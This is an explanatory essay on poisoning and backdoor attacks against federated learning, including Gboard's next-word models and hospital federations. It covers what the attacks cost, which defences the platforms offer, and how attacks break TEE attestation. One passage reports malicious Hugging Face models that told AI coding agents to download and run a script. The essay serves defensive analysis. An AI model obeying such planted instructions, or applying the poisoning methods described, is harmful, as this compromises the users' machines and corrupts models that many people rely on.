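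An attacker's phones might also take part more often than other people's, because the attacker can leave them idle and charging all day, which makes them nearly always eligible to train. The European Portuguese next-word prediction model took 530 rounds of training, which required at least 3.4 million contributions, or about four per phone. The busiest phone took part eight times. If all the attacker's phones matched it, they would have about twice the influence of the same number of average phones, even if the attacker didn't tamper with the timer that limits how often they can train.

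Hijacked devices may be cheaper than new ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume a price of $1 for each device in a botnet of, for example, traffic cameras or Wi-Fi routers. Since only 1% of these devices have the relevant app, a genuine participant with real data costs $100. At these prices, their attacks on a photograph classifier, described earlier, would cost between $250 and $20,000:

| Attack | Cost | Model's best accuracy |
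|---|---|---|
| 200 compromised participants | $20,000 | 10.61% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.49% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78% |

The prices are assumptions, but the large price gap between real and fake participants is plausible. *MPAF* (2022) points out that hijacking real devices gets harder as malware scanners improve.

Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake participants because they think an operator that lets in millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before using federated learning. This is good advice, but their limits therefore apply to operators with strong checks. A small company that cannot tell a phone from an emulator has no reason to expect an attacker to control only 0.01% of participants.

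They also suggest that a team able to hijack phones could simply change the app on them to imitate a poisoned model. But that would affect only the hijacked phones, while an attacker who used 1,660 phones to poison the Brazilian Portuguese model could reach the other 16.6 million.

For hospitals, such small percentages have no meaning, since even one hospital is 2% of a federation of 50 and takes part in every round. What matters under plain averaging is the chance that an attacker controls at least one of them. If n hospitals each have an independent probability p of an intruder reaching the training server in a given year, that chance is

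1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, the chance that an intruder has broken into a given hospital's server. If p were 1% and break-ins were independent, the chance of at least one break-in would be 4% for four hospitals, 10% for ten and 39% for 50. Most such intruders would want a ransom and have no interest in the model.

### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the backdoors that the 2021 study left out. The researchers trained models with 100 participants, and the server chose ten of them at random in each round. Between 1% and 10% of the participants were hostile, and the server used plain averaging with no defence.

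They call shares of 1% to 10% realistic, although these are 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. With only 100 participants, they could not have tested a share below 1%. A system of this size looks more like a large group of organisations than the users of a phone keyboard, except that organisations would normally all take part in every round.

Chen and colleagues compared two conditions. In the idealised one, participants had similar data, equally fast machines and reliable connections. In the practical one, their data differed, slow machines did less training, and some updates never arrived. They averaged the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training and measured how much it fluctuated, whereas researchers usually report the rate after the last round.

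Under idealised conditions, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the six datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

- On small photographs, film reviews and news articles, several backdoors still had high success rates.
- On hospital discharge records from Texas, a backdoor tied to unusual inputs worked consistently with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Three other attacks did much worse.
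- On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a particular hostile share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed.

Adding hostile participants did not always make a backdoor stronger. The attack's success also varied from round to round, especially on photographs, handwritten characters and the two sets of tabular records. This variation makes an attack less dependable, because the attacker does not choose which round's model the operator releases. But a backdoor that is active in half of the late rounds still has roughly an even chance of being active in the released version.

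The results on hospital records are the most relevant to the medical federations described earlier. The records come from real patients, and the backdoor was effective and hard to notice. But the experiment divided the records artificially among 100 participants, and no hospital would hold such a small part of a state's records.

Chen and colleagues may also have made the attackers too weak. They assume that a practical attacker would not enlarge its updates, because doing so noticeably reduces accuracy on the main task. But enlarging updates allows a single participant to replace the model, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this without affecting that accuracy. The attack based on the Bagdasaryan method did badly on shopping records, perhaps because it could not enlarge its updates.

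Some of the argument for assuming weaker attackers relies on a calculation that needs correcting. Earlier studies often let an attacker take part in several rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues reply that this is "almost impossible", because if the server chooses 10% of participants each round, an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of 0.1^5, or 0.001%.

That is the probability that one particular participant is chosen in five particular rounds. An attacker with ten of the 100 participants doesn't need the same one each time. The probability that a round includes at least one of the ten is

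1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67%

and the probability that this happens in five given rounds is 0.67^5, or about 13%. Their training runs lasted 500 to 2,000 rounds, so a streak of five was practically certain to occur somewhere. With a single hostile participant, such a streak would indeed be rare: the chance of one occurring during 2,000 rounds is about 2%.

They also calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 participants to be 99% sure of having at least four in a round. This is a good reason to doubt attacks that need four participants acting together, but one participant can be enough under plain averaging.

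Shejwalkar and colleagues measured untargeted attacks by very few participants, while Chen and colleagues published results only for backdoors, with many more hostile participants. Neither study tested backdoors in rounds as large as Gboard's.

### Which defences the platforms offer

Existing federated learning software may not include a robust aggregation rule. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities, and found that only three listed one. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower offer Krum and a related rule, Bulyan. Products from Google, Microsoft, Huawei, ByteDance and Baidu listed none. All 14 platforms supported some privacy protection.

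Six of the 14 platforms are only simulators for research. Of the eight that the survey describes as suitable for real applications, two listed a robust aggregation rule. Five of the nine industrial platforms did not list secure aggregation, so an operator using one of those five could at least inspect the updates unless it hid them in another way.

The survey does not show which defences operators use. A company can add its own defence to a platform that has none, or leave a built-in defence such as Krum switched off. The survey's entry for Google lists no protection against poisoning, yet Gboard's phones cap the size of their updates. The survey also leaves out NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL, two platforms that medical projects have used.

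Still, the list fits other evidence. Mozaffari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that averaging was the only rule that real applications used, because of its efficiency. Shejwalkar and colleagues had said the same in 2021. If so, many operators rely on attackers being few or uninterested, and have no other defence.

### Could coding agents make attacks cheaper?

The 2021 cost estimate assumed that an attacker would need a skilled engineering team to work out how the app trains its model and to redo much of this work whenever Google changed it. For a smaller language, where the phones for a 0.01% share might cost about $2,000, the team would be the main expense.

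AI agents can now do much more of this kind of work. One measure of their ability is the length of the tasks they complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. METR, the non-profit that developed this measure, wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In March 2025 they had managed about an hour.

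AI agents have probably reduced the engineering work needed to poison updates, but this is an inference from METR's measurements of general software work, which did not cover attacks on federated systems. The inference is strongest for tasks with a clear test of success, such as changing an app so that it still connects to the server and uploads a chosen update. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and may not have sped up elsewhere.

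Agents help the attacker less with obtaining the phones, keeping them from failing Google's device checks and finding a buyer for the poisoned model. Operators can also use the same agents to look for weaknesses in their own apps. The cost argument from 2021 is still probably weaker than it was, particularly for small languages and small companies, but nobody has measured by how much.

### No documented attack

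Brief web and news searches in early December 2026 found no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed federated model. A chapter by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, in *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, is meant to give examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles. According to its abstract, these come from documented incidents, academic research or industry sources, so any given example may not be a real attack.

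The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that they are rare. Google has trained keyboard models on people's phones for years, and a crude attack that repeatedly ruined them would have been hard to overlook. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about backdoors and small losses of accuracy, which attackers design to escape notice. Even an operator that notices a problem may be unable to tell an attack from a mistake. Gboard's software can also use updates briefly without keeping them, as Xu and colleagues explain, which protects privacy but leaves investigators little to examine.

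An operator that does find an attack may not disclose it. Data breach laws require hospitals to report when patient records are exposed, but a poisoned update may not expose any. If operators detected and published one attack in 20, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no reports after ten attacks. If they detected and published half of all attacks, the chance would be 0.1%.

Tampering is easier to find in public models, which anyone can download, than in a federation, where outsiders have no access to the updates. In November 2026 the security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer,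 and three instructed AI coding agents to download and run a script. The attackers had not poisoned the training but had altered a small script inside each model file that runs with every prompt.

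## Can hardware prove what a participant ran?

The defences described so far check an update's size, direction or effect on the model. An operator could instead ask for evidence of how the participant produced the update. If each of the ten hospitals in the earlier example had to prove that it ran the agreed training program, the intruder could no longer simply send −19.

Remote attestation can supply part of the evidence of what a participant ran. Google now also uses it in the other direction, so phones can check that a server will handle their data as promised.

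### Remote attestation step by step

Attestation begins in the factory. The manufacturer gives each processor its own secret, from which the processor derives a signing key, and issues a certificate for that key. When an operator later wants to check a hospital's training server, a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The server loads the training program into a TEE, and the processor calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
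2. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
3. The operator sends a random number, so that the hospital cannot reply with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the hash, its firmware version, the program's public key and the random number.
5. The operator checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
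6. From then on, the operator accepts only updates signed with the program's private key.

The operating system and other software that the program depends on could interfere with it. In the system that Eichner and colleagues describe, the hardware therefore hashes the first software to start, and each layer hashes the next, up to the application. Outsiders also need to know which program a hash belongs to, so Google publishes the source code and build instructions. Anyone can then build the program and check that they get the same hash.

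### Checks on phones

On Android, an app can ask Google's Play Integrity service for a signed verdict and pass it to the app's server. The verdict covers whether the app is a version that Google Play distributed and whether the phone is a certified device with its system software intact. On newer phones, a key held in the hardware supports the result. These checks make it much harder to pass off an emulator or a crudely modified app as a real participant.

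But the verdict does not cover the training the app does later. Malware in the manufacturer's firmware may also pass, because the check treats that firmware as genuine. Some people have passed the check on modified phones by using signing keys leaked from other devices. Google revokes these keys when it finds them.

Running the training inside a TEE on the phone would give stronger evidence. Many phones have a small protected area for payment keys and fingerprints, but ordinary apps can't train a model in it. Eichner and colleagues used TEEs only on servers because, they wrote, TEEs were not widely available on phones, and because their code had to fit into apps that other companies build, sometimes from private source code.

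### OpenFL and the hospital's server

Hospitals have more suitable hardware. *OpenFL* (Foley, Sheller and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source library started by Intel and the University of Pennsylvania. A federation of 71 clinical sites used it to train a model that finds the boundaries of brain tumours. All members receive the code and agree on a training plan before the first round, so each hospital's security staff can read what will run. The paper recommends TEEs to make sure nobody changes the code afterwards.

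OpenFL's protection uses Intel's SGX, which sets aside a region of memory called an enclave that even the operating system cannot read. Parvanov and Shah, two Intel engineers, explain how a federation would check a hospital's server. SGX produces a signed report when the server starts. An Intel service compares the report with the federation's rules on hardware, firmware and training code, and issues a signed token if it complies. The hospitals can check the central server in the same way.

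Hardware attestation would help against an intruder with administrator rights, who could otherwise edit the training software. The attested program could also cap the length of the update before signing it, which would take far less computation than the cryptographic proofs in RoFL.

A valid report shows which software ran, but not whether the data are correct. An intruder could relabel the scans in the hospital's storage, and the genuine program would then calculate and sign a harmful update. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *ExclaveFL* that the usual reports don't measure the dataset, so a participant can change its data between rounds without changing the report.

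A federation could also require a hash of the dataset. The operator would then notice if the records changed during training, but the hash wouldn't show whether a scan was falsely labelled to begin with. Attestation therefore limits the attacker to data poisoning. This still helps the operator, because data poisoning took far more hostile participants in the Reddit experiment.

Guo and colleagues propose a more detailed record. Their system measures the code, inputs and outputs of every training task and enters signed statements about them in a public ledger, so that an auditor can trace which dataset went into which update. The system increased training time by up to 9%. The design relies on a new kind of protected area, an "exclave", which prevents tampering but does not keep its contents secret. Most known attacks on TEEs steal secrets, and a hospital can already see its own records. No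 processor supports exclaves yet, so the prototype uses AMD's existing TEEs.

OpenFL will eventually need different hardware too. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and support existing systems into the early 2030s (*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Its replacement, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) lists heavy overhead and the lack of GPU support among the drawbacks of older designs such as SGX. Foley and colleagues, however, had described recent TEEs as running at nearly normal speed.

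### When the participant holds the machine

Server TEEs protect much better against the owner's software than against physical attacks by the owner. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. It cost under $1,000 and used largely second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. On current server processors, the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. The researchers used these repetitions to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could sign a valid report for any program, including one running outside a TEE.

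*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, even cheaper device, which costs $159 in parts and can be installed in a single brief visit. It blocks some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to give their own program the hash of a legitimate one, and their program passed attestation.

Manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because its TEEs do not protect against physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

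This may be acceptable in a cloud company's datacentre, where guards and locked racks keep strangers away from the machines. In federated learning, the hospital that guards the machine is also the party the operator wants to check. Installing a device like DDRop requires physical access, which an employee who can enter the server room has and a ransomware gang working over the internet does not.

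A stolen key can be used remotely, though, so an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and try to sign false reports on behalf of a hospital. Ordinary attestation might not reveal this, because it identifies the software and the processor type but not the organisation that manages the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related attack that silently redirects a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

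*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it manages. An operator could then reject a report from any other processor, even if the report was signed with a stolen key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its own chip. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. But Sakurai assumes that the organisation keeps attackers away from its own machines, so the method does not protect against a hospital that attacks its own server.

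Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one against AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines much as TDX does. The attack interferes with the processor's start-up so that part of the memory protection never switches on. The attacker can then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation report.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers read and changed memory in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor they tested. The attacker needs control of the BIOS (the software that starts the computer), the hypervisor (the software that runs its virtual machines), and a device such as a graphics card. A hospital's administrators normally control all of these, and an intruder who has taken over their accounts might too. AMD planned to send server makers new platform firmware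 against Mior in December 2026.

Exclaves might not be safe from this, because the AMD version that Guo and colleagues outline relies on the same table of memory permissions that Mior leaves partly unprotected.

Operators can reduce the risk by rejecting reports from processors with outdated firmware, but this check does not protect against every flaw. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret from which EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, derives its attestation keys.

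Attestation is still worth having for hospitals. It would stop an intruder who only edits the training script, and few ransomware gangs have a reason to attempt anything like Mior. It protects much less against a determined insider, who has access to both the server and the records.

### Google's new system for Gboard

An operator can also avoid needing proof of what a participant ran by moving the training to its own servers. In Google's 2026 redesign of Gboard training, the model trains in TEEs on Google's servers, and the phones check the servers.

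In the process Daly and colleagues describe, a phone first obtains an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in TEEs. The key comes with an access policy, which contains the exact Python program allowed to process the data and the hashes of the software that will run it. The phone verifies that both the key service's software and the policy appear in a public log that Google can add to but cannot secretly delete from. The phone then encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.

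Later, the key service releases the decryption key only to a TEE running the software and program specified in the policy. This TEE can share the work with other TEEs after checking their attestation reports. Google's engineers receive only what the program releases, and outsiders can read the program to verify that it adds the noise required for differential privacy. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example, but the system enforces expiry only on a best-effort basis.

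The new system reached more phones and trained models faster:

| | Training on phones | Training in server TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the Japanese model | 8.5 million phones | 17.8 million uploads |
| Time taken to gather them | 38 days, including training | About six days, before training |
| Most rounds one phone could join (English model, 5,000 rounds) | 8 | 3 |
| Time to train the English model | Two months | Three weeks |
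| Privacy budget of the English model | 0.641 | 0.215 |

The privacy budget is measured in zCDP, and as with ε, a smaller number means stronger protection. The budget shrank to a third largely because the server can now schedule the data. A phone that trains locally takes part whenever it is idle and charging, whereas the new program has all the uploads before it starts and can use them equally often, with long gaps between uses. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as fast with the new English model as with the old one.

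So far Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which phones could already train. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs in the server TEEs.

### What a hostile phone can still do

Daly and colleagues report no poisoning tests, so the effects on an attacker described here are inferred from the design. A hostile phone can no longer forge an update, because it doesn't send one. It also can't skip the cap on the update's length, because the program on the server applies the cap. An attacker no longer gains extra influence by leaving a phone idle and charging all day, because the program uses all uploads about equally often.

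Someone who controls a phone can still supply false data. A modified app could upload thousands of invented sentences containing a brand name without anyone typing them. The phone can verify that the server runs the published program, but this doesn't show the server that a person typed the text. Google still needs other ways to keep out fake phones, and its engineers can't read a suspicious upload because it is encrypted.

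The program in the TEE can read each phone's data, however. Unlike a server that uses secure aggregation, it could calculate each phone's update, compare it with the others and discard outliers, without revealing any individual update to Google. The paper does not describe such a filter, and adding one would complicate the privacy guarantee, because one phone's data could then affect whether the program counts another's.

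Attackers could also read the filter in the public log before choosing what to upload. A filter that processes one phone's data at a time could stay secret, since the system lets engineers load private code for such processing without weakening the guarantee.

The redesign reverses a position from 2021, when researchers including Google staff strongly disfavoured sending raw examples to a TEE on a server. There is still reason for caution because, if the TEE fails, an attacker gets the text people typed and not just updates calculated from it.

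Google's system runs on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and both have been vulnerable to attacks published in 2026. One of these, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software read data from inside AMD processors. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. They argue that a leak would require both a hardware failure and someone on the operator's side willing to exploit it.

The redesign therefore makes update poisoning harder at some risk to privacy. People who control only phones cannot attach a device to Google's servers, but Google's staff might be able to, and the system should also protect phone owners from them.

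### Could hospitals upload their records?

Eichner and colleagues suggest that processing data centrally in trusted execution environments (TEEs) could greatly simplify training among organisations. Hospitals could no longer replace their updates, and the program running in the TEE could compare units and labels across all the records before training. A hostile hospital could still upload false records, which might make up a quarter of the data in a federation of four.

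The law probably allows this in many cases, but encryption alone does not make it lawful. Under the GDPR, the hospital would still need a legal basis for the upload and a contract with whoever runs the servers. In the United States, a company that stores identifiable patient records for a hospital needs a HIPAA contract even if the records are encrypted and the company has no key. Hospitals already store records with cloud companies on such terms. National laws and ethics approvals may add conditions. A project that promised patients their records would stay inside the hospital would have to revisit that promise.

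Hospitals may decline to pool their records in a central trusted execution environment (TEE) even where the law permits it, because a successful attack on the TEE could expose every participating hospital's records at once. Today, a break-in at one hospital exposes only that hospital's records.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

A participant could also prove mathematically that it trained correctly. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the participant commits to its dataset and proves that its update came from running the agreed program on that dataset, without revealing the data or the intermediate steps. A device attached to the memory would not help anyone forge such a proof.

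Zero-knowledge proofs of training take a long time to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a system that took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that rate, a hospital with 1,600 scans would need 25 hours to prove a single pass through its data. Newer systems may be faster, but a phone that trains for a few minutes while charging could not produce such a proof. The hospital perhaps could, if the federation ran only a few rounds, but its proof would be equally valid if the scans had false labels.
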